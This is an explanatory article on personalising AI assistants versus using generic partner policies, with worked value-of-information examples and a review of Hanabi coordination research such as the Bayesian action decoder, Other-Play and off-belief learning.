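# Should an AI assistant model its particular user or act as a generic partner?

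## Partner models and generic partners

AI assistants work with people who differ in what they know, what they want and how they like things done. A designer can give the assistant a *partner model*, a representation of one particular partner's beliefs, knowledge, goals, preferences or habits. Or the designer can build a *generic partner*, which uses one policy for everyone and keeps no information about the individual beyond the current exchange. Both approaches, and many mixtures of them, appear in cooperative games, household robotics, coding tools and chatbots.

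Take one medical question, answered two ways. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, a benchmark for assistants that must find out what a user needs, describe a user called Alice who has little medical knowledge and needs emotional support. An assistant with no information about Alice gives the standard reply, built around the clinical reasoning behind the diagnosis. An assistant that has learned about Alice reaches the same medical conclusion but spends its words on reassurance and plain language. Both replies are correct, and Alice is much better off with the second. (A medical student would probably prefer the clinical one. The student could even be Alice: Li and colleagues point out that the same person may want precise terminology while revising for an exam and plain words in an emergency of her own. So a note reading "prefers plain language" can be right on Monday and wrong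 on Tuesday.)

### What there is to know about a partner

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant why a test keeps failing. The programmer thinks the database is at fault, but the server's clock is wrong. To correct the programmer's *belief*, the assistant needs to represent it without adopting it. The programmer's *goal* might be to ship tonight or to understand the bug properly. A *preference* for code over prose affects how the answer should look. If the two have worked together for a while, "the usual cleanup" may stand for five particular steps. This is a *convention*, an arbitrary but shared way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners use it.

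Skill at the task helps an assistant learn some of these things but hardly helps with others. An assistant that is good enough at debugging can often work out what the programmer has misunderstood. But however good it is at loading dishwashers, it can't work out from that skill whether a stranger sorts dishes by size or by material, since either way is fine. The dishwasher example comes from *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024), which uses household chores as a test for this reason.

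*Mind Modeling* (2026) argues that an assistant should centre its model of the user on mental states and treat preferences and habits mostly as evidence about them. This has some merit, because a user who keeps asking for shorter answers might be an expert, in a hurry, or reading on a phone. If the reason is hurry, a record that lists only "likes short answers" will be wrong once the hurry is over. But mental states are harder to infer, since beliefs and intentions are further from what the assistant observes.

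Conventions also make it hard to separate knowing a person from knowing people in general. *From partners to populations* (2021) models speakers who start out uncertain about what a new partner takes words to mean, learn from how that partner uses them, and carry over part of what they learn to the next partner. The model accounts for both how pairs shorten their descriptions as they keep talking and how conventions emerge across the whole population. A generic partner can use the population's conventions, but it can't use a pair's private shorthand, at least until the other person uses it in the current exchange.

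### Three degrees of partner knowledge

At one end, the assistant follows a fixed policy and treats the same request the same way, no matter who sends it or how they reacted to the last answer.

*Within-session adaptation* means adjusting to a partner from what they do in the current exchange, without keeping a record afterwards. In the simulated chore that Newman and colleagues study, a person picks up a dish, the robot puts it on the top rack, and the person moves it to the bottom. The robot then places the next similar dish on the bottom. Their method uses a large pretrained model to set the starting values of a small one, so the first guess is generic, and the small model then updates after each of the person's corrections. It made better first placements than small models without that start, and it adapted about as well as a large model retrained during the task, with far less computation.

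The furthest degree is a stored *user profile*, a text or vector that sums up one user and goes to the model in later exchanges. *MAPLE* (2026), a design for assistants with memory, gives the example of Sarah, who prefers code-first explanations, and Marcus, who prefers conceptual ones. When Sarah asks a question, the system looks up her relevant preferences and adds them to the model's prompt. If Marcus asks the same question, the system adds his preferences instead, and he gets a different answer. The stored material can be a summary of attributes or passages from old conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with each separately and with both.

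When an assistant stores what it infers about a user, its mistakes last longer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract lasting facts about users from real chat logs and asked annotators to check them. From a single translation request, the model concluded that a user was learning French. Overgeneralisations like this made up 53.9% of the cases that annotators found doubtful. An assistant that makes this mistake within a session loses it when the session ends, but one that saves it to a profile uses it again whenever it seems relevant.

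### Policies, partners and scores

In research on cooperative agents, a *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed so far. S(policy, partner) is the average score that a policy and a partner achieve together. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or mixture of partners.

*Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself. It takes few resources, but it is well known for producing agents that coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small task in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Copies can succeed with any rule for choosing a goal because they share it, but a new partner may follow a different rule. Testing an agent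 with partners from separate training runs, called *cross-play*, exposes the problem. In this task, agents that had practised by self-play on many layouts coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also practised with a varied set of partners.

*Zero-shot coordination* is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the broader problem of joining teammates one did not train with and may have to learn about while acting, for instance by inferring which of several known types a teammate belongs to. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all teammates have identical rewards, and allows a solution to be either static or adaptable.

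Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many experiments replace them with a *human proxy*, a program trained on human play. The usual method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. A proxy can be a fair first check, but it reproduces how people acted with the partners they had in the recordings, and real people may react differently to a new kind of partner.

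### What knowing the partner is worth

The generic aim is to find the one policy with the highest average S over all the partners an assistant will meet. (A *population-robust* policy is one trained for this average, or sometimes for the worst case.) With full knowledge of each partner, the assistant could use the best response to that partner every time. The difference is the most that partner knowledge can add:

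*value of knowing the partner = average over partners of the best S for that partner − best average S of any single policy*

Decision theorists call the same quantity the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative, and it is zero when one policy is best for everybody.

In an invented example, 60% of an assistant's users are novices and 40% are experts, and the assistant can answer at length or briefly.

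| | Worth to a novice | Worth to an expert | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Short answer | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Best answer for each user | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best generic policy is always to answer at length, for 7.6. Perfect knowledge gives 10, so knowledge is worth 2.4.

That figure depends on what else the assistant could do. Suppose it could give a layered answer, with a short summary on top and the detail below, which is worth 8.5 to everyone. Knowing the user would then add only 1.5, even though the assistant has learned nothing about any user. *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search*, by Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, reports a similar result for web search. The researchers asked 15 people which results they personally wanted for queries such as "cancer", and then worked out ideal rankings. On the five queries with enough raters, the best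 single ranking for the whole group beat the search engine's by 23%, and the best ranking for each individual beat it by 38%. The sample is tiny, and the researchers expected the group figure to fall with more people. Still, more than half of the possible improvement needed no knowledge of the individual.

### Acting on a guess

Real assistants have guesses. Let the guess be right with probability q, for novices and experts alike. A right guess scores 10. A wrong one gives novices the short answer and experts the long one, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. Acting on the guess therefore scores

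10q + 2.8(1 − q) = 2.8 + 7.2q,

which beats 7.6 only when q exceeds two thirds. A guess that is right 60% of the time scores 7.12, so the assistant would do better to ignore it. (With the layered answer available, the bar rises to about 79%.) An assistant that can tell how reliable its guess is doesn't have to lose anything here, because it can fall back on the long answer unless it puts the chance of an expert above four in seven.

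In practice, many systems seem to act on weak guesses or use good information badly. Li and colleagues scored models with no information about a simulated user, after a chance to ask up to five questions, and with the user's full list of preferences. They computed how much of the gap between no information and full information the questions closed. In the example above, that share would be 3q − 2, which is negative when q is below two thirds. It was negative in 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, meaning that the attempt to personalise made the answers fit the user worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier and asked only about 1.5 questions on average, so the rate may well be lower now. In the same tests, giving models the complete preferences cut their accuracy on the underlying problems from 65.2% to 61.8%, which is harder to attribute to bad guessing. These models did not meet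 the formula's assumption that an assistant makes perfect use of what it knows.

Newer models have the same problem, though it is less severe. Zhang, Liu and August gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only user attributes that human annotators had judged relevant. The annotators, who were not the users themselves, rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than generic ones. By contrast, *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) reports an experiment in which 331 people wrote a marketing plan with a randomly assigned assistant that was personalised, partly personalised or generic. The personalised assistant led to significantly better campaigns. This is better evidence about usefulness than third-party ratings, but it covers only one task.

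The two kinds of knowledge can also work together. *Potential for Personalization* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2009) scored search rankings by how close they came to each searcher's own ideal ranking, which would score 1. The ordinary web ranking scored 0.57. Rankings from personal data alone scored 0.47 when based on the content of a person's files and 0.53 when based on the sites they had visited. A blend of all three scored 0.59. Personal data was a poor replacement for the search engine's general data, but adding it gave a small but real improvement.

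An assistant can also ask the user. In the example, a question that settles the matter is worth asking if its burden on the user is less than 2.4, or less than 0.72 if the assistant already has a guess that is right 90% of the time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) build agents that weigh a question's value against its burden before interrupting. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, these agents matched or beat hand-tuned rules for when to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of learning a hidden fact by the loss that can result from not knowing it, and uses facts that don't change the best plan as controls. By that measure, much personal information has no value to an assistant, even if it reveals a lot about the user.

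### One policy that adapts

Now suppose each user makes ten requests in a session instead of one, and their reaction to the first answer shows whether they are a novice or an expert. An assistant that always answers at length scores 76. One that answers at length once and then adapts scores 7.6 + 90 = 97.6. One that starts with a correct stored profile scores 100.

The adapting assistant still follows one policy for everyone, but the policy has memory, so its next action depends on the exchange so far. A designer who maximises the population average gets this policy when policies with memory are allowed. A partner model and a generic partner are therefore not strict opposites. In this session, adaptation gains 21.6 of the 24 points that knowing the partner could add, and the stored profile adds the other 2.4. If each session had only one request, adaptation would have no time to help, and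 the profile would supply the entire gain.

An agent can learn this kind of adaptation without being trained to classify its partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent with memory to play a cooperative cooking game. They rewarded it for its average score across a varied population of partners and also trained it to predict what the game would look like a moment later. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal state whether its partner was a beginner or well trained, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In one kitchen, an example agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a weak partner it tended to use the pot that would get at least one soup finished.

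According to the paper, however, the agent captured a partner's broad skill but not their particular intentions. Newman and colleagues give a reason to expect such limits: personal preferences are too many and too varied for a training population to cover, and people form new ones as they repeat a task. An agent may learn from a population that skill varies and how to respond to it, but still not know how to help someone who wants the blue dishes at the bottom.

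## The Bayesian action decoder in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The rules let them say very little, so they do well only if they can work out why a partner made a particular move. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) built an agent that does this with explicit probabilities. The agent, called the Bayesian action decoder (BAD), infers what its partner can see from what the partner does, without using any information about that partner as an individual.

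### The rules, and what a hint means

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward. Together they build one pile per colour, from 1 to 5. Each card on a pile is worth one point, so a perfect score is 25.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches, such as "your second and fourth cards are red". Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and discarding a card or completing a pile restores one. A played card scores if it comes next on its pile. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all the piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the deck runs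 out.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team has 25 cards to play, and it usually takes two hints to name both the colour and the rank of a card. One hint can cover several cards, but literal hints still can't identify all 25.

So players read more into a hint than its words. Suppose Ann holds a red 1, nobody has played a red card yet, and Bob tells her only that the card is red. Taken literally, the hint fits any red card. But Bob can give only a few hints and is unlikely to use one on a red 4 this early, so Ann plays the card. Foerster and colleagues point out that the literal part of a hint would mean just as much if a random program had given it. The rest of the meaning comes from Bob's choice of this hint over the others.

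### A belief that both players share

To read Bob's hint well, Ann has to consider what he would have done if her cards had been different. That depends on what Bob thinks she already knows, which depends on how he thinks she read his earlier hints, and so on.

Experienced players do reason several levels deep about each other's beliefs. In a move called the finesse, one player gives a second player a hint that will tempt them into playing a card too early. A third player sees the mistake coming and infers that the hint makes sense only if they hold the missing card themselves (usually the one they drew last) and should play it first. To infer this, the third player has to reason about what the first player expects the second to believe.

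Models of *nested beliefs* directly represent Ann's beliefs about the cards, her beliefs about Bob's beliefs, her beliefs about his beliefs about hers, and so on, with no natural end. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that in general no finite summary captures everything an agent would need.

BAD instead uses a *public belief*, which is the probability of each possible arrangement of the hidden cards, given only what both players have observed: the piles, the discards, the hints and each other's moves. Ann can see Bob's cards, but she treats them as unknown when she calculates the public belief because Bob can't see them. Both players use the same procedure and get the same answer, so neither has to estimate the other's version, and the regress stops. This works only because each player knows the other's procedure, including the policy the other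 uses to choose moves.

An agent that acted on the public belief alone would ignore everything it sees privately. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) avoids this by introducing an imaginary third party, the *public agent*, that has only the public information. Because the public agent can't see Ann's cards, it chooses a rule, called a *partial policy*, that assigns Bob a move for every hand Ann might be holding. Bob then looks at Ann's real cards and makes the move that the rule gives for them.

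This loses nothing and can make a good strategy easier to find. In a small example from Nayyar and colleagues, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses one of two actions. A direct search has to compare 256 joint strategies. A coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately, comparing 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in total.

### The update, worked by hand

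At the start of a turn, the public agent picks a partial policy. The acting player applies it to the cards they see and makes the resulting move. Both players then rule out every hand for which the partial policy would have produced a different move, and rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Let *h* be a hand the acting player might be looking at, *u* the move that both players observe, and *π̂* the partial policy. The update is

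*P(h | u, π̂) = 1[π̂(h) = u] × P(h) / Σ 1[π̂(h′) = u] × P(h′)*

P(h) is the public belief before the move. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all possible hands h′.

In an invented position, earlier hints have narrowed Ann's newest card to a green 1 or a green 4. No green card is on the piles or among the discards. That leaves three green 1s and two green 4s, so the public belief is 0.6 for the 1 and 0.4 for the 4. Only the 1 is playable. Ann also holds an older red card and an older blue card, so Bob can truthfully hint either colour. Under the partial policy for this turn, Bob hints red if the newest card is the green 1 and blue if it is the green 4.

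Bob hints red. Then

*P(green 1 | red) = (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4) = 1*

Ann plays her newest card and scores a point, although the hint literally described a different card. If the rule had told Bob to hint red in both cases, the same hint would have left the belief at 0.6. The information in a move therefore depends on what the policy would have done if Ann had held different cards.

As long as Bob follows the policy, the exact update cannot rule out the true hand, because that hand led to his move.

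### Fitting the method to the full game

A two-player game starts with about 62 trillion possible pairs of hands, far too many to track. BAD therefore uses a *factorised* belief, which stores a separate set of probabilities for each card position and multiplies them as if the cards were independent:

*P(all hidden cards) ≈ P(card 1) × P(card 2) × … × P(card 10)*

The cards are not really independent, because if Ann probably holds the only green 5, Bob probably doesn't. BAD partly corrects for this by repeatedly updating its estimate for each position, subtracting the copies of a card that the other positions probably hold.

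The update after a move is approximate too. BAD draws sample hands from the current belief, 3,000 at a time in training and 20,000 in the final tests, and checks which move the partial policy would make with each. If most sampled hands with a green 1 in some position lead to the observed move, BAD raises the probability of a green 1 there relative to cards that seldom lead to that move.

The partial policy is also too large to write out because it needs an entry for every hand, so a neural network represents it. Given the public information and one possible hand, the network produces probabilities for the 20 possible moves, and a random draw selects one. If Bob made that draw privately, Ann wouldn't know what he would have drawn for other hands, and she couldn't do the update. So before the game the players share a *random seed*, a number that lets both of them reproduce every draw.

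The seed also solves a problem in training. Agents that learn by trial and error have to try random moves, but a random move carries little information about what the player saw. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) shows that if moves are completely random, the belief after a move is the same as before it. With BAD, the whole rule is random, but both players know which rule applies. A red hint can mean "play" in one training game and "wait" in the next, and the partner decodes it correctly both times.

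### Scores and learned conventions

Foerster and colleagues first tried BAD on a small matrix game. Two players each receive one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, and the second sees that action before responding. Players who never communicate can get 8 points every time, but if the first player's action reveals their card, the pair can get 10. BAD averaged about 9.5, clearly better than a standard learning method.

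In two-player Hanabi, BAD set a record when playing with a copy of itself.

| Agent | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written rules) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Network with memory, basic card beliefs | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| Network with memory, corrected card beliefs | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |

(These scores let a team keep its points after losing its third life. Under the published rules such a game scores zero, and BAD's average falls to 23.917, which was still the best at the time.)

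The two networks with memory are the most useful comparison. They received beliefs based only on hints and card counts, and had to learn any conventions without an explicit update. The better one scored within about a quarter of a point of BAD, so the Bayesian update helped, but agents could do nearly as well without it. Hu and Foerster soon dropped the update. During training, their Simplified Action Decoder lets agents see the move a partner considers best alongside the one it tries. It scored 24.08 under the stricter rule, with less computation. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports that the best two-player average had reached 24.62 by that year.

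BAD's hints conveyed more than their literal meaning. During its games, the full public belief had about 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than a belief based only on literal hints and card counts. Literal hints might do better than they did in this comparison, because BAD chose its hints partly for their conventional meaning, and a team that relied on the words alone would presumably choose different ones.

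In one easily spotted convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner should play their newest card, and the partner did so on the next move in over 80% of cases. This is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours for this message, although nothing in the rules of Hanabi favours red and yellow.

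David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, looked through some of BAD's games and found that a person could understand most of its conventions. Some of them conveyed information through what a player *didn't* do. BAD normally discarded its newest card, and its partner was very quick to protect a 5 in that position. When the partner did something else, BAD could usually conclude that the card wasn't a 5. The formula needs no special rule to produce this inference, since it eliminates the hands for which the partner would have protected the card.

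Wu also found a mistake late in one game. Although the players shared a policy, a hint shifted the probabilities away from the true card, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. He suspected that training had put little weight on such endings because errors there lost few points.

### The same update with the opposite convention

Suppose Ann has the same green card but a new Bob as her partner, who hints blue for the green 1 and red for the green 4. His convention is just as good as hers, but Ann still assumes he is using hers.

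| Ann's newest card | Belief before the hint | Rule Ann assumes | Rule Bob follows | Ann's belief after "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 1 | 0.6 | Hint red | Hint blue | 1 |
| Green 4 | 0.4 | Hint blue | Hint red | 0 |

The card is the green 4, so Bob hints red. Ann does exactly the same calculation as before and becomes certain that she holds the green 1. She plays it, and the team loses a life. Before the hint she gave the true card a probability of 0.4, so she would have been better off ignoring Bob. If the card had been the green 1, Bob would have hinted blue, and she would have held back a playable card. (BAD mixes 1% of the belief based on literal hints into its final belief to keep it stable. Here that would leave the true card at 0.4%, which is too little to change her mind.)

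Ann could protect herself by being unsure about Bob. Suppose she gives a probability *c* to his sharing her convention and the rest to his using the opposite one. After a red hint, her belief in the green 1 becomes

*0.6c / (0.6c + 0.4(1 − c))*

At c = 0.9 this is about 0.93. At c = 0.5 it stays at 0.6, so the hint gives her no information about her newest card. She could then learn which convention Bob uses from one misplayed card and read his next hint correctly, but only if she had a belief about Bob's policy as well as about the cards. BAD has no belief about Bob's policy and in effect fixes c at 1. When a card turns out to be a 4, BAD corrects its belief about the cards but keeps interpreting Bob's hints in the same way.

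A partner can also make a move that the assumed policy never makes. The update then rules out every possible hand, and the formula divides by zero. SmartBot, which also tracks public knowledge assuming that everyone plays as it does, failed in a very similar way. When Bard and colleagues paired it with agents trained by self-play, it crashed because they made moves it assumed no player would make, and after simple repairs the team scored zero.

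### What BAD knows about its partner

BAD's partner model represents in detail what the partner can see and what both players can infer, and it is updated after every move. It does not learn the partner's habits, skill or conventions, because it takes the partner's whole policy as given. In this respect BAD is a generic partner, though it tracks the current exchange closely. A programming assistant built this way would infer which error message a programmer is looking at from how they worded a question, assuming that every programmer words questions by the same known rule.

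The same premise does less harm in poker. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) also use public beliefs in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. They acknowledge that a human opponent doesn't announce a policy, so the agent can't know the true probabilities of the opponent's cards. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can find a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Hanabi has no such guarantee, because a hint is only useful if the partner reads it as intended.

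Players can also do without a common belief. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play Hanabi, and in one set-up each player kept its own written notes on what every other player knew. Two players' notes about a third could disagree, which can't happen with a public belief, but keeping such notes doesn't require the players to agree on a policy in advance. In simpler set-ups without these notes, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points with copies of themselves, well below BAD. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

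Bard and colleagues proposed testing agents with unfamiliar partners after giving them ten of those partners' own games to learn from. BAD has no component that could learn from those games. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, replaced the exact update with a network trained on games by several different agents. With an agent it had never encountered, the network predicted hidden cards almost as well as one trained on that agent's own games. A player using the network's output scored 12.4 points with unfamiliar self-play agents, compared with 10.3 for a similar player without it. Those agents averaged about 24 with copies of themselves, so the network recovered only a small part of the points lost with unfamiliar partners.

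## Other-Play and Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

The Bayesian action decoder interprets a hint correctly only if its partner follows the policy it assumes. Strangers at a board game club can't arrange that, and neither can two companies that build their agents separately. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which training method designers should use when their agents will meet without having agreed on how to play. Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent to avoid arbitrary choices that a stranger could just as easily reverse.

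### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

A pair that practises together will settle on one of the 1.0 levers and earn 1.0 every time. But the nine 1.0 levers are indistinguishable, so two people from different pairs choose the same one with probability 1/9, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, and if both pull it they get 0.9. Self-play would never choose it, because it is the worst lever for partners who practise together. Hu and colleagues trained agents with self-play and with Other-Play, 30 times each. The Other-Play agents all chose the 0.9 lever, while the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other self-play runs.

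If both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability *p* and otherwise pick one of the others at random, their average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is highest at p = 1, so mixing in other levers doesn't help.

(Real people might do better, since somebody would probably notice that one lever was red, or nearest the door. Hu and colleagues rule out such clues on purpose. That makes the problem cleaner, but it also removes the shared background that people use to coordinate with strangers.)

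The general method relies on *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling a game's states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Let φ be a relabelling and φ(π) the policy π after that relabelling. Self-play looks for the policy with the highest S(π, π). Other-Play looks for the one with the highest

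*average over all φ of S(π, φ(π))*

If a policy always pulls the third lever, its relabelled partner pulls each of the nine interchangeable levers equally often, so their average score is 1/9. A policy that always pulls the odd lever averages 0.9, because relabelling never moves that lever.

### Shuffling the colours

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so relabelling them doesn't change the game. At the start of each training game, the program randomly relabels the five colours for each player separately. A card that Bob sees as red may look blue to Ann, and his "red" hint then reaches her as "blue".

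BAD learned a convention in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" means "play your newest card". With shuffled colours, Bob's red hint reaches Ann as red or yellow only two times in five, so the convention no longer helps and the agents don't learn it. A hint of "3" is still a "3" under every shuffle, so the agents can still learn conventions about ranks.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, which had replaced BAD's explicit update. They trained 12 agents of each variety, using four network designs, and then paired the agents.

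| Training method | With its training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play + card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play + card prediction + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents scored nearly perfectly with their training partners but very poorly with each other. Other-Play closed much of this gap while barely lowering scores with training partners. So did card prediction, an extra training task in which the agent guesses whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. This task probably helps because it ties the agent's play more closely to what the hints literally reveal. The best result came from combining the two methods.

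Shuffling the colours can't remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all colours alike, so shuffling doesn't remove it, but a stranger would have no reason to guess it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, though teams kept their points when this happened. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

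This self-play agent was stronger than those that scored 2.52. It coordinated well with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, averaging 20.99 in cross-play, but still did badly with people.

### Reading moves without a convention

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it blocks only the conventions that break them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how the agent interprets its partner instead. An agent trained this way reads all *past* moves as if a fixed base policy had made them. For *future* moves, it expects both players to use the policy it is learning. If π₀ is the base policy and π₁ the one being learned, the agent judges a position by

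*the average score if both players follow π₁ from here, over the hidden cards that are likely if both had followed π₀ until now*

The simplest base policy picks moves at random. Suppose again that Ann's newest card is a green 1 with probability 0.6 and a green 4 with probability 0.4, and Bob tells her that an older card is red. A random player would give this hint equally often in both cases, so her belief that the newest card is a green 1 stays at 0.6, and she learns only that the older card is red. A private code can't develop under this rule, because Ann's training never lets her read any other meaning into "red".

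Hu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of randomness in choosing moves, each base policy leads to exactly one learned policy. In theory, designers who start from the same base policy will therefore end up with the same agent, which Other-Play does not guarantee.

A small game shows why the past and the future need separate assumptions. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or quit and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quit and gain 0.5.

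Self-play agents use the light as a code. They earn 10 with their training partner but average about 0 in cross-play, because half of the separately trained agents use the opposite code. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so he would quit for 0.5 if he had only the light to go on. Alice therefore removes the barrier and Bob guesses correctly, which earns 5 with any partner trained the same way.

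An agent that learned a best response to a random partner would miss this. A random Bob might guess wrong or quit even after seeing the pet, so Alice would take her 1 point rather than give up 5 points to show it to him. Off-belief learning treats Bob's past moves as random but expects him to make sensible use of what he sees.

### Stacking levels

Agents that read hints only literally averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi, and 20.85 when paired with agents from other training runs, which is surprisingly high for play without conventions. They were certain of both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played.

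Hu and colleagues then used this level-1 policy as the base for a second round. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them. Level-1 players tend to give hints about useful cards, so the level-2 agent takes a hint as a sign that the card is worth playing or keeping. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base, and so on. Each round adds one step of inference. Because the lower level is fixed, separate runs should add much the same step.

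| Agent | With itself | Cross-play | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The last column shows scores with a partner trained by behaviour cloning on human games. Even the literal agent did better with this partner than Other-Play did, and most of the further gain came at level 2. Higher levels didn't help with every partner. With an agent that used rank hints to signal that a card should be played, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

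People infer a good deal from Hanabi hints beyond their literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often played cards would be expected to fail if players knew only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards with how often they actually failed. In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the expected failure rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. For off-belief agents, the gap grew from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. This suggests that the higher-level agents risk plays based on a hint's implied meaning about as readily as people do, though a similar gap doesn't mean they use the same conventions.

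The same study has evidence that people also read intentions into hints from programs. In older games with hand-written agents, people's plays failed 14.4% of the time when the agent chose hints to prompt a particular action, and 34.4% when it chose hints only to be informative. Judged by the literal content of the hints, the plays were about equally risky. The difference also appeared within the same participants, so it can't be fully explained by stronger players being paired with the better agent. People who expect a hint to suggest an action can make mistakes when their partner intends only its literal content.

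### Programs that stand in for people

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies that anyone can test against. They collected 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, whose players use a documented family of conventions called H-group.

Dizdarević and colleagues first used behaviour cloning to train copies of human players. The copies made bad mistakes in positions that people seldom reach, and they scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with themselves. The researchers therefore trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the copied behaviour. The two finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games and averaged 22.55 and 22.97. They predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games, slightly fewer than the copies had. They gave hints about as often as people do, and had about as much information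 about the cards they played.

These are decent checks, but none had people play with the proxies, a test that Dizdarević and colleagues say is still needed. The source games also overrepresent strong play. The 1,858 games that the team released for others to train on all scored at least 13 and averaged 23.37, while *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports an average of 18.52 for a separate collection from the same site with no minimum score.

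Entrants play 1,000 games with the proxies, which run on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. These were the first two-player results:

| Method | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a cloned human model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play (training with a varied population) | none | 14.01 | 16 |
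| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| *Best response, full data* | *about 101,000* | *22.59* | *23* |
| *The proxies themselves* | *about 101,000* | *22.76* | *23* |

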